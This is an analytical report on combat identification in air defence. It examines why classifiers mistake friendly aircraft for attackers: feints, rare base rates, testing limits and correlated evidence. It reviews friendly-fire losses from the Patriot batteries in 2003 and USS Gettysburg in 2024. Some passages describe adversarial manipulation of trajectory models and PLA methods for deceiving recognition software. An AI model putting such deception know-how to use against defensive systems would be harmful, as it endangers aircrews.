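| Training data | Friendly aircraft with the profile declared hostile | Attackers with the profile declared hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime flights only | 15,000 of 15,000 | 600 of 600 |
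| Feints included | 0 of 15,000 | 0 of 600 |

The retrained classifier gives the correct probability, but it now misses 600 attackers. Lowering the threshold below 4% restores the results in the first row of the table. Even if the program declared only a random selection of these aircraft hostile, it would on average declare 25 friendly aircraft hostile for every attacker it caught.

This is the extreme case, in which the classifier can't distinguish a feint from an attack. In practice, the two may differ in some detail, and training on feints can help the classifier find it. Suppose one such detail appears in 80% of the attacks with this profile and in 10% of the friendly flights. The likelihood ratio for the detail is 8, which raises the odds from 0.04 to 0.32 and the probability to 24%. If the system declares only aircraft with this detail hostile, it catches 480 attackers but also misidentifies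 1,500 friendly aircraft. That is about three friendly aircraft for each attacker instead of 25, a large improvement but still far too many for firing missiles. To reach a probability of 90%, the detail would have to be 225 times as common among attackers as among friendly crews.

The planners of a feint will try to remove such details, because the enemy's radars could detect them too. If both sides use similar sensors, a feint that deceives the enemy well leaves the friendly battery with little evidence to distinguish it from a real attack.

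An attacker may benefit from the retrained classifier's caution. Egypt held repeated exercises at the Suez Canal before attacking across it in October 1973, and Israeli officers had grown used to seeing its troops mass on the bank. An opponent could condition a classifier the same way by flying the profile harmlessly many times, if the defenders added those tracks to the training set. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report for the US Air Force, warns that an adversary may manipulate data when developers retrain a model after deployment, as well as during its first training.

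People can also miss an attacker that resembles a friend. In January 2024, a drone killed American soldiers at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported preliminary accounts that the defenders may have taken it for an American drone returning to base. If those accounts are right, the defenders missed a hostile drone, a mistake that becomes more likely when defenders learn to expect friendly aircraft on an approach.

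Nobody seems to have measured the drawbacks of such retraining for aircraft, but a study of road traffic measured something similar. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested models that predict where nearby vehicles will go against attacks that slightly altered a vehicle's recorded path to make the prediction wrong. The changes here are calculated from one model's published average errors at the milder of two attack strengths.

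| Defence | Error on ordinary traffic | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked examples added to the training data | up 13% | down 19% |
| Adversarial training, which creates new attacks as training proceeds | up 34% | down 21% |
| Smoothing the paths before prediction | up 45% | down 28% |

Every defence reduced the error under attack but made ordinary predictions worse. The study's own method did best overall, so part of this decline comes from the training method, and engineers may be able to reduce it further. A better method can't help with identical profiles, because the data contain nothing to tell them apart.

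### Evidence that attackers and feints do not share

The defenders can avoid this trade-off only with evidence that distinguishes an attacker from a friend flying the same profile. IFF is the obvious candidate, since an attacker shouldn't be able to give a valid encrypted reply.

Suppose no attacker replies and 5% of friendly aircraft fail to reply. In peacetime, 25 of the 500 friendly aircraft with this profile would be silent, as would all 600 attackers, so a silent aircraft with this profile would be hostile 96% of the time. During the deception campaign, the same failure rate would leave 750 friendly aircraft silent, and the probability that a silent aircraft with this profile was hostile would be 44%.

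But crews on deceptive flights may switch their transponders off. If 80% of the friendly aircraft with the profile, or 12,000, are silent, then only about 5% of silent aircraft with the profile are hostile. A classifier trained in peacetime would still report a 96% chance that such an aircraft is hostile. It has learned to treat the profile and the missing reply as separate warnings, but during a silent feint they have the same harmless cause.

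Shared flight intentions avoid this problem because the aircraft doesn't need to transmit. Suppose the battery receives a list of expected flights that covers 99% of the friendly aircraft with this profile, and that no attacker matches an entry. The list then omits only 150 friendly aircraft.

| Evidence in addition to the profile | Attackers | Friendly aircraft | Probability of hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
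| None | 600 | 15,000 | 4% |
| No IFF reply, transponders normally on | 600 | 750 | 44% |
| No IFF reply, most transponders off | 600 | 12,000 | 5% |
| Not on a list covering 99% of friendly flights | 600 | 150 | 80% |

The list has to be nearly complete. If it covers 90% of the flights, 1,500 friendly aircraft are missing from it and the probability drops to 29%. The battery must also match each track to the right entry, which is harder when a crew is late or has changed its route.

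It may be enough for the planners to tell the battery that friendly aircraft will cross a certain area between certain times, without revealing the purpose of the flight. Even this is dangerous if the enemy learns of it, because an attacker could arrive in the same place at the same time and pass as friendly.

Draper recommends combining classifiers that use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that combining sensor types reduces the risk from altered inputs. This makes sense when the deception works on only one kind of sensor, but it helps less when a friendly manoeuvre looks like an attack. A camera that confirms a friendly fighter is flying low and fast adds little unless it can also show who operates the aircraft.

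### The nearest experiments

No public experiment appears to have tested whether a trained classifier mistakes a friendly crew's deceptive flight for an attack. The closest studies are attempts to distinguish enemy feints from enemy attacks.

In *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* (2021), Teng, Song and colleagues trained a neural network on 8,000 samples from a combat simulator and tested it on 2,000. Most of the team worked at China's Air Force Engineering University. Every target was an enemy aircraft with one of seven intentions, including attack, feint, reconnaissance and retreat. The network received 12 successive readings of 16 features, such as speed, distance, type of manoeuvre and whether the aircraft's radar was on. It identified the intention correctly 90.5% of the time.

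The network confused feints with attacks, among other pairs, which Teng and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the two and to deception. They give error rates for a version that predicts the last of the 12 readings half a second in advance. It found 90.6% of the attacks, and 82.3% of the samples it labelled "attack" were attacks. If the test set had the same mix as the whole collection, it contained about 360 attacks. The network found about 326 of them and wrongly labelled about 70 other samples as attacks.

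The network also failed to recognize about 53 of roughly 363 feints, so it mistook at most about 15% of them for attacks. That rate could be higher for real feints. A computer assigned the labels by rule, and experts corrected only the ambiguous ones, so the simulated feints probably differed from the attacks in ways that the network could learn. A crew that wants its feint to look real would try to avoid such differences. Accuracy also dropped to about 70% when the network had to predict two readings ahead, which is only one second.

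Xia and colleagues argued in 2023 that deliberate false moves can mislead models that rely on data alone. They wrote that no existing study had shown how to detect intentional deception in air combat, and proposed a second check for any aircraft labelled "attack". The check calculates a score from the aircraft's speed and acceleration, the balance of forces, the enemy's motivation and the pilot's preference for aggressive or cautious flying. A score below 0.5 means the aircraft has no clear tendency to attack.

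In Xia and colleagues' one simulated case, the score was 0.41, and the check changed the label from "attack" to "feint". But they did not know the pilot's motivation or preference, so they set both to 0.5, and they used an expert's estimate for the balance of forces. Sensors can't measure any of these three inputs, and knowing the pilot's motivation would make the rest of the calculation almost unnecessary. A single case also can't show how often the check would mistake a real attack for a feint.

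Bhutia and colleagues deal with the related problem of a target whose intent changes during the encounter. Their program measures how far each new piece of evidence differs from what it has accumulated. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the program discards the old evidence and starts again. When a crew turns away from a mock attack, the evidence from its approach therefore soon stops counting against it. Before the turn, the program has only the approach as evidence, and a missile may already be in the air by the time the crew turns away.

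### Research on altered tracks

Altered inputs are easier to study than feints because a researcher can change recorded data on a computer. *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Rowe, 2023), from the Naval Postgraduate School, tested eight machine-learning methods on real ship tracks from US coastal waters. The methods learned to predict a ship's type from ten features, in order to catch ships that report a false identity. Rowe's team then changed the features by increasing amounts and measured the effect on accuracy.

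The effect on accuracy varied widely between methods. Simple logistic models, a logistic neural network and Naive Bayes lost the most accuracy, while the nearest-neighbour method lost none. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell only from 100% to 99.7% under large changes. Accuracy sometimes rose as the changes grew. For Naive Bayes, a change in one direction reduced accuracy far more than an equal change in the other.

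Rowe found no major vulnerabilities and thinks changes large enough to do serious damage would be easy to notice. I would be careful with the random forest's result, because its perfect accuracy before any change is suspicious. Random forests and nearest-neighbour methods can memorize their training examples, so a test that included those examples, or near-copies of them, would make both methods look more robust than they are. The data also contained few military ships, which were among the hardest to classify.

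As a defence, Rowe proposes training several different models on the same data and treating frequent disagreement as a warning, because an input designed to fool one model rarely fools the others. But this won't catch a friendly feint. If the training data link a profile with attackers, all the models will learn the link and classify the friendly aircraft as hostile.

Researchers on driverless cars have calculated misleading paths that a real vehicle could drive. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of vehicle motion to keep the paths realistic, and still raised the prediction error by more than 50%. In simulation, the wrong predictions could make a driverless car leave the road or hit another vehicle. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) found that requiring realistic, physically possible paths can greatly reduce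 the effect on some measures of error. It also found attacks that made a dangerous vehicle seem safe, even to a state-of-the-art model. These studies show that movement alone can mislead a trained model, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the rules of the test, and I wouldn't apply the percentages to aircraft.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) observed that paths calculated to mislead a prediction model often change acceleration, which is rare in normal driving, and used this to detect them. A friendly feint need not include any such unusual movement, because the pilot is flying an ordinary attack profile in a real aircraft.

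### Chinese writing on decoys and recognition

Chinese military writers treat an opponent's recognition software as a target. Defense One's November 2025 article *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls "counter-AI warfare". A series in the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, proposed attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together. The methods include coatings and transmitters that make a vehicle look like a different one to radar and heat sensors, and even imitate the other vehicle's engine vibration. Other PLA analysts recommend manoeuvring in unexpected ways, so that the movements no longer match the patterns an opponent's software was trained on.

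In an August 2023 exercise, pilots from a Chinese air force drone regiment had to sort real targets from fake ones. Air-defence units prioritise training against very low-flying attackers, and Chinese studies of the subject combine decoys and deceptive signatures with AI-aided recognition. In a ground exercise at Zhurihe, one side used decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units and troops. The other side, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys, revealed its own positions and lost more than half of its firing units.

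The account of the deception at Zhurihe comes from the commander who carried it out, and Defense One gives no error rates for the targeting software. A human crew might have fired at the same decoys. The article is good evidence that the PLA is thinking about such methods and practising some of them, but it can't show how well they work against a trained classifier.

Unexpected manoeuvres can also cause trouble for the side that uses them. If Chinese crews fly in ways that are missing from an opponent's training data, a Chinese classifier trained on routine flights may be just as likely to misread them. Chinese planners would have to add such flights to the training data or warn their own batteries, with the same risk of missing attackers or losing secrecy.

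*PLA Daily* has also warned that commanders may come to depend on AI and amplify the biases in its training data. It recommends adding deception to simulations and running war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice. These measures should help with decoys, which an officer may recognize from a detail the software doesn't use. In a friendly feint, the officer and the classifier have the same attack profile to go on, so the officer has no better reason to hold fire unless someone has passed on the flight plan.

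## Why rare attacks produce many false alarms

When attackers are rare, most of the aircraft that a classifier labels hostile can be friendly, even if the classifier hardly ever misjudges an aircraft and no friendly crew flies like an attacker. There are so many friendly aircraft that even a tiny share of them, wrongly labelled hostile, can outnumber all the attackers.

### Two figures that are easy to confuse

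The *false-hostile rate* is the share of friendly and neutral aircraft that the classifier declares hostile. A crew deciding whether to fire needs a different figure, the share of hostile verdicts that are wrong. Even if the classifier declares only one in 1,000 friendly or neutral aircraft hostile, more than one in 1,000 of its hostile verdicts may be wrong.

The link between the two is the *base rate*, the share of observed objects that are in fact hostile. Bayes' rule, used in its odds form for the attack profile, says that the share of hostile verdicts that are right equals the attackers declared hostile divided by everything declared hostile. In symbols:

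share right = s × b / (s × b + q × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s the share of attackers that the classifier declares hostile and q the false-hostile rate.

The 2003 Iraq war gives a realistic base rate for attacks. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Suppose a classifier had classified each missile and flight once, detecting 99% of the attacks and mistaking only 0.1% of the friendly flights for attacks.

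| | Number | Declared hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Missile attacks | 9 | 8.9 |
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 41 |

Only 18% of its hostile identifications would have been correct. Its overall accuracy would still have been 99.9%, but a program that called everything friendly would have scored 99.98%. Similarly, calling every track commercial would have scored well in the Naval Postgraduate School's experiment.

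For nine in ten alarms to be true, there could be only about one false alarm alongside the 8.9 correct ones. The false-hostile rate would have to fall to 0.99 / 41,000, or about 0.0024%, roughly a fortieth of the original rate. Catching more attacks would hardly help, since a perfect detector would add only 0.1 correct alarms.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives the general requirement for tools that American courts use to predict violent crime by defendants awaiting trial. If a is the share of alarms that must be right, then

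likelihood ratio needed = a / (1 − a) × (1 − b) / b

With nine attacks and 41,000 friendly sorties, the likelihood ratio must be 9 × 4,556, or about 41,000, for nine in ten alarms to be correct. The hypothetical classifier's ratio is only 99% / 0.1% = 990. The formula applies to a neural network, a fixed rule or a human operator, because it does not depend on how the verdict is reached.

### What the 2003 figures leave out

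One sortie may lead to many classifications, because several batteries may track the same aircraft and each may judge it many times. The Defense Science Board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft by 60 Patriot units "in the millions", which fits 41,000 sorties × 60 units = 2.46 million. But many sorties never come within range of a battery. If only one in ten did, the classifier would produce about four false alarms, and 68% of its alarms would be correct.

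The calculation counts only the nine missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003), a news article, cites an Army report that documents 23 Iraqi missile launches. If the classifier had processed all 23, the share of its alarms that were correct would have risen to 36%. The calculation also assumes that every friendly flight is equally likely to be misclassified, whereas a real classifier would probably make most of its mistakes on a few unusual flights.

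Patriot's friendly losses were rare per sortie but made up a large share of its engagements. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. That is one friendly loss per 20,500 sorties, or 0.005%, but 18% of the engagements. These figures count only launches, so they omit any false alarm that a crew recognized in time. They also describe the batteries and their crews together, so they can't be used as a classifier's error rate.

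### The same classifier in another phase of the war

If 1,000 attackers and 1,000 friendly aircraft are in the air, the same hypothetical classifier labels 990 attackers and one friendly aircraft as hostile, so 99.9% of its alarms are right.

| Friendly aircraft per attacker | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,556 (Iraq, 2003) | 18% |
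| 10,000 | 9% |

The Patriot crews of 2003 had prepared for conditions nearer the top of this table. The Defense Science Board says the system operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, a design that heavy missile attacks would have called for. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the coalition instead gained control of the air quickly, so the batteries mostly saw allied planes.

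A threshold set for the quiet phase misses many attackers in a mass attack. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the false-hostile rate to 0.0024% but catches only 60% of attackers. With 1,000 attackers among 1,000 friendly aircraft, it misses 400 attackers instead of ten and labels about one fewer friendly aircraft hostile.

People also adjust their thresholds, though not always for good reasons. *Avoiding Fratricide* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) reports that air-defence gunners in exercises were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile if "enemy" aircraft had just attacked them. An attack is some evidence that more attackers are coming, but friendly fighters may also arrive then, in pursuit of the attackers.

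A classifier's percentages depend on the base rate in its training data. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of each class, as Nagy recommends, so the uncorrected percentages apply only where attackers and friendly aircraft are about equally common. They are simple to correct if someone knows the real ratio. For example, an output of 99.9% means odds of about 990 to 1 that the aircraft is an attacker. If there are 4,556 friendly aircraft per attacker, dividing by 4,556 gives odds of 0.217 to 1, or a probability of 18%.

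The displayed probabilities are now accurate, but the classifier is no better at separating attackers from friends. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio the same at every corresponding threshold. If the battery keeps a 50% threshold, the corrected classifier will declare nothing hostile, just like the classifier retrained on friendly feints.

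### How many error-free trials are enough

Testing a false-hostile rate of 0.0024% takes an enormous number of friendly aircraft. Suppose the true rate is p and the classifier makes no errors in n independent trials. The chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

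p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They state the rule for samples of more than 30 cases.

To support a claim that the false-hostile rate is below 0.0024%, a developer therefore needs about 124,000 friendly trials without an error. That is three times the total number of sorties the coalition flew in those 30 days. If the classifier makes a single error, the requirement rises to about 196,000 trials. Even a classifier with half the permitted error rate would probably fail the 124,000-trial test, because it would make 1.5 errors on average and have only a 22% chance of making none.

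Published tests are much smaller than this. NASA's radar test had 59 tracks, so even a perfect score would have supported only the claim that the error rate was below 5%. The Classi-Fly collection has 182,325 flights, but these come from only 6,014 aircraft, mostly in peacetime traffic.

Attacks are even harder to test on, because there are so few of them. Catching nine out of nine is compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing as many as 28% of attacks. (With so few cases the approximation 3 / n is too rough, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

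The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. For example, multiplying the upper limit for a classifier's errors by the upper limit for transponder failures can greatly overstate the danger to friendly aircraft. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including existing knowledge from other sources, because a deliberately cautious estimate can do harm when it is used in a later decision. In air defence, an exaggerated false-hostile rate could lead a commander to hold fire during a real attack. But earlier results can replace new trials only if they come from similar aircraft and conditions, and that similarity is in doubt when a battery moves to a new war.

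### Why a hundred looks are not a hundred trials

A developer might hope to reach 124,000 trials by classifying 1,240 friendly flights 100 times each. But whatever misleads the classifier on one look, such as a dead transponder or an unfamiliar load under the wings, is usually still there a second later. With a correlation of 0.9 between looks at the same flight, the formula for effective sample size gives

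124,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.9) ≈ 1,380

A clean test would then support a false-hostile rate of only about 0.22%, some 90 times the target.

The same mistake can make a crew far too sure of an alarm. Suppose the classifier declares an aircraft hostile on two successive looks. If the looks were independent, the second would multiply the odds by another 990 and raise the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 18% to 99.5%. But suppose the classifier repeats its error on 90% of the friendly aircraft it misjudges once, and catches again 99% of the attackers it catches once. The second look then multiplies the odds by only 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1, and the probability rises only to 19%.

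More looks at a track can add false alarms if one hostile verdict is enough to label it hostile. At a false-hostile rate of 0.1% per look, a friendly aircraft that gets 60 independent looks has a 5.8% chance of at least one hostile verdict. The chance is lower if the looks are correlated, but a system that keeps the most hostile verdict it has reached for each track will still accumulate mistakes.

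### Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

Nine correct alarms in ten is an arbitrary target. To choose a threshold properly, a commander has to compare the harm from a false hostile with the harm from a missed one. If p is the probability that an aircraft is hostile, declaring it hostile has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false hostile. Not declaring it hostile has an expected cost of p × the cost of a missed hostile. Declaring it hostile is therefore the cheaper choice when

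p / (1 − p) > cost of a false hostile / cost of a missed hostile

| Commander's judgement | Probability needed | Act on an 18% alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| A false hostile is nine times as bad | 90% | no |
| Both errors are equally bad | 50% | no |
| A missed hostile is ten times as bad | 9% | yes |

In the last case, under the rule, the battery should act on alarms that are wrong more than four times out of five. If every alarm led to a successful launch, the battery would destroy 41 friendly aircraft to stop nine missiles. That could be the lesser harm only if each missile would otherwise cause more harm than the loss of 4.6 aircraft and their crews. A missile with a chemical warhead heading for a crowded camp might, but most of the nine probably would not.

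The Office of Technology Assessment gives two cases with opposite thresholds for treating an aircraft as hostile. An aircraft carrier is so valuable that, during hostilities, the US Navy treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least not a threat. Fighter pilots defending a wide area make the opposite assumption, because other defenders further back can still stop an intruder they let through. Shooting down a friend is equally bad in both cases, but letting an attacker pass is worse near a carrier.

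Strict rules can also lead to friendly deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions an allegation that identification requirements in the 1991 Gulf War let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet. The Defense Department was uncertain but believed a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet.

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, works out thresholds for five labels that engineers were developing for Aegis: hostile, unknown but assumed enemy, unknown, unknown but assumed friend, and friend. In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an engagement. The middle labels let a crew prepare or investigate instead of having to either fire or ignore the contact, and these responses do less harm than a mistaken launch.

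With invented penalties for errors and nine friends for every attacker, Ralston's method requires a likelihood ratio of 81 before it declares an aircraft hostile. His four hypothetical sources of evidence are mediocre, and the system declares only 13% of attackers hostile. It also declares 0.06% of friends hostile, so about 96% of its hostile verdicts are right. The system labels another 65% of attackers "unknown, assume enemy", which keeps the crew's attention on them.

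Ralston then raises the share of friends to 99%, which he says could happen after several days of a successful air campaign. The required likelihood ratio rises to 891. No combination of evidence from the four sources reaches that ratio, so the best policy under the assumed penalties for error is never to declare anything hostile.

### How independent evidence changes the result

When sources of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ralston adds three sources to his original four. The last column of this table is calculated from his invented percentages.

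| Sign that an aircraft is hostile | Share of attackers | Share of friends | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply | 90% | 40% | 2.25 |
| Looks hostile to an observer | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Sensors recognize a hostile type | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Data network reports it as hostile | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Breaks the airspace rules | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Came from a hostile area | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
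| Commits a hostile act | 40% | 5% | 8 |

The first four signs together give a ratio of 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270, which is below the threshold of 891, while all seven give 7,200, which is well above it. At a setting that catches half the attackers, the extra sources cut the share of friends declared hostile from about 1% to 0.2%. But at the 2003 rate of 4,556 friends per attacker, even an aircraft showing all seven signs would have only a 61% chance of being hostile.

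Better sources remove more false alarms. Suppose a battery follows each of the hypothetical classifier's alarms with an IFF query that clears 97.6% of friends and no attackers. Only one of the 41 false alarms remains, and nine in ten of the alarms left are true. The two checks, with false-hostile rates of 0.1% and 2.4%, together match a single classifier with a rate of 0.0024%. They also appear to need far less testing, since the rule of three requires about 3,000 error-free trials for the first and 125 for the second.

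That reduction in false alarms depends on the two checks failing independently, which testing each one separately can't establish. A silent feint or a battle-damaged jet is likely to fail both. If half of the 41 misjudged aircraft also failed to reply, about 20 false alarms would remain, and only 30% of the remaining alarms would be true. Testers would have to count how many of the aircraft the classifier gets wrong also fail the IFF check. At a false-hostile rate of 0.1%, they would need around 100,000 friendly trials to find 100 misjudged aircraft.

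NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, has a chapter on combining sources that depend on one another. Ralston leaves such dependence out of his examples and lists it as a subject for further research. He expects the hardest step in practice to be estimating how well each source performs, and the record of IFF in Iraq supports this. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted Mode 4 system performed "very poorly" there, as it had in many training exercises. If the query cleared only 80% of friends, eight false alarms would remain beside the nine true ones, even with no correlation between the sources.

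## Friendly aircraft shot down by their own side

A failed transponder alone doesn't usually cause defenders to shoot down a friendly aircraft, because they have other ways to recognize it. In the best-documented friendly-fire cases, several of these methods failed at once.

No public account of the cases below mentions a trained classifier. The Patriot batteries used fixed rules to classify tracks in 2003, and a ship's captain decided to fire in 2024. The cases therefore can't show that machine learning failed, but they show what evidence a trained classifier would have received, and so where it might have helped.

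| Aircraft lost | What the defenders thought they were firing at | Main findings come from |
|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, March 2003 | a missile attacking their radar | a British board of inquiry |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | a ballistic missile that didn't exist | a US Army inquiry and an Army psychologist |
| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | an anti-ship cruise missile | a US Navy investigation |
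| Three US F-15Es, March 2026 | not publicly known | news reports and brief official statements |

### The Tornado that matched a missile's profile

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission, killing both crew members. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry, whose conclusions the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, attributed the loss to a series of failures.

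The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. A crew that detects one approaching is probably its target. Patriot recognized such missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

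The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. A ground engineer had checked the Tornado's IFF before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The board suspected a power failure, which the crew may not have been warned about. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted mode. A Mode 1 query might have saved the aircraft if only the encrypted mode had failed, but a transponder without power could not have answered in either mode.

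The Patriot crew had reached Kuwait before much of its equipment. Its communications set was still on the way from the United States, so the crew contacted its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a nearby battery. As a result, it lacked a full picture of the surrounding air traffic. With that picture, the board thought, the crew would have been more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft whose transponder wasn't working. More broadly, the Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships often failed to share tracks or match them with each other.

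The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had received little training on false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

Accounts differ on how far the crew controlled the launch. The board wrote that the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Army's response to the 2003 losses, also calls the launch permissible self-defence. But he blames both losses on the Army's reliance on Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

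Requiring both a suspicious profile and a missing IFF reply may seem a strong safeguard, but near an air base it can fail quite often. Suppose 100 friendly aircraft a day descend past a battery. Of these, 5% fit the broad missile criteria and 2% have a transponder that doesn't work. If the two are unrelated, the number that meet both conditions is

100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 aircraft a day

That is three aircraft in a 30-day war. With narrower criteria that only 0.5% of descents fit, the figure drops to 0.3, even if transponders fail just as often. These invented numbers show why the board cared so much about how broad the criteria were.

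A trained classifier might well have helped here. Tornados had flown patrols over southern Iraq from Ali Al Salem for years before the war, so developers could have recorded many friendly descents into that base. The classifier could have learned from those tracks that an aircraft descending there was probably about to land.

A classifier could also have repeated the mistake. The developers would have needed examples of anti-radiation missiles, probably simulated ones. If they had simulated every type in the world and included as many missiles as landings, the classifier would have greatly overestimated how common such missiles were near Ali Al Salem. Like the actual system, it would also have received no reply from the aircraft's dead transponder. The engineers could have achieved much of the benefit without machine learning by narrowing the written criteria.

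### The F/A-18 that nobody classified

Commanders reacted to the loss of the Tornado by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley says the commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before a launch.

A day or two after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar when his equipment warned him that a radar had locked on to his aircraft.

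On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. According to Hawley, the system had registered a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from battalion headquarters, wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

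The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own radar seeker near the expected target and destroys the target by hitting it. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft.

In this account, the system never declared the F/A-18 hostile. A classifier that perfectly distinguished friendly from enemy aircraft would have made no difference, because the battery was not trying to identify an aircraft. The F/A-18's IFF couldn't have prevented the launch either, because the battery would have queried a different track.

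A program trained to recognize false tracks might have helped. It could have learned how interference differs from a real missile's echoes, but only from recordings of similar interference. The interference a radar receives depends on which other transmitters are operating nearby, and a peacetime test range would hardly have reproduced the coalition's mixture of Patriot units, other radars and jammers. Comparing the track with one from another radar could also have exposed the error, unless the same interference affected both radars.

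The order to make the launchers ready would still have been dangerous, because the battery's settings had combined two decisions that US doctrine treats as separate, preparing to engage and engaging. The director either didn't know they were combined or forgot it under pressure, and a classifier can't correct a misunderstanding about what an order will make the system do.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it believed he had enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He has a personal stake, having warned the Army in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automation. His explanation of the second loss is still persuasive, because the accident depended on a combination of settings that one short order could trigger.

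An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement rules were adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft to mistake for a target. Patriot used the adapted rules in much lower and busier airspace.

Hawley calls the resulting rules too "brittle" for that airspace. One engineer's recollection isn't enough to establish how much of the Safeguard logic was still in use by 2003, after several upgrades. But the Tornado case doesn't depend on that history, since the board found that the missile criteria were too broad for Iraq.

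### USS Gettysburg fires at returning jets

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets in the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting from the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group that was attacking ships in the area. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed another F/A-18.

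The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times gives the following sequence of events from the 152-page investigation.

| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches planned strikes. |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, stops working. |
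| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike jets to air defence. |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires at two returning jets. A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us". |
| Until about 11:30 p.m. | The officer in charge of the strike group's watch gives no order to cease fire. |

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts the first shot shortly before 2 a.m. local time, roughly half an hour earlier than the other account. It also says the carrier had been in the Red Sea for seven days rather than ten. Air Force Times supports the shorter figure, reporting that the Gettysburg arrived on 18 December, four days after the carrier.

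The first jet was serving as a tanker and was about to land, and the second had recently taken fuel from it. A jet returning to a carrier flies towards the ship, as an attacking missile does. The watch team aboard the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The system showed the two jets as "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

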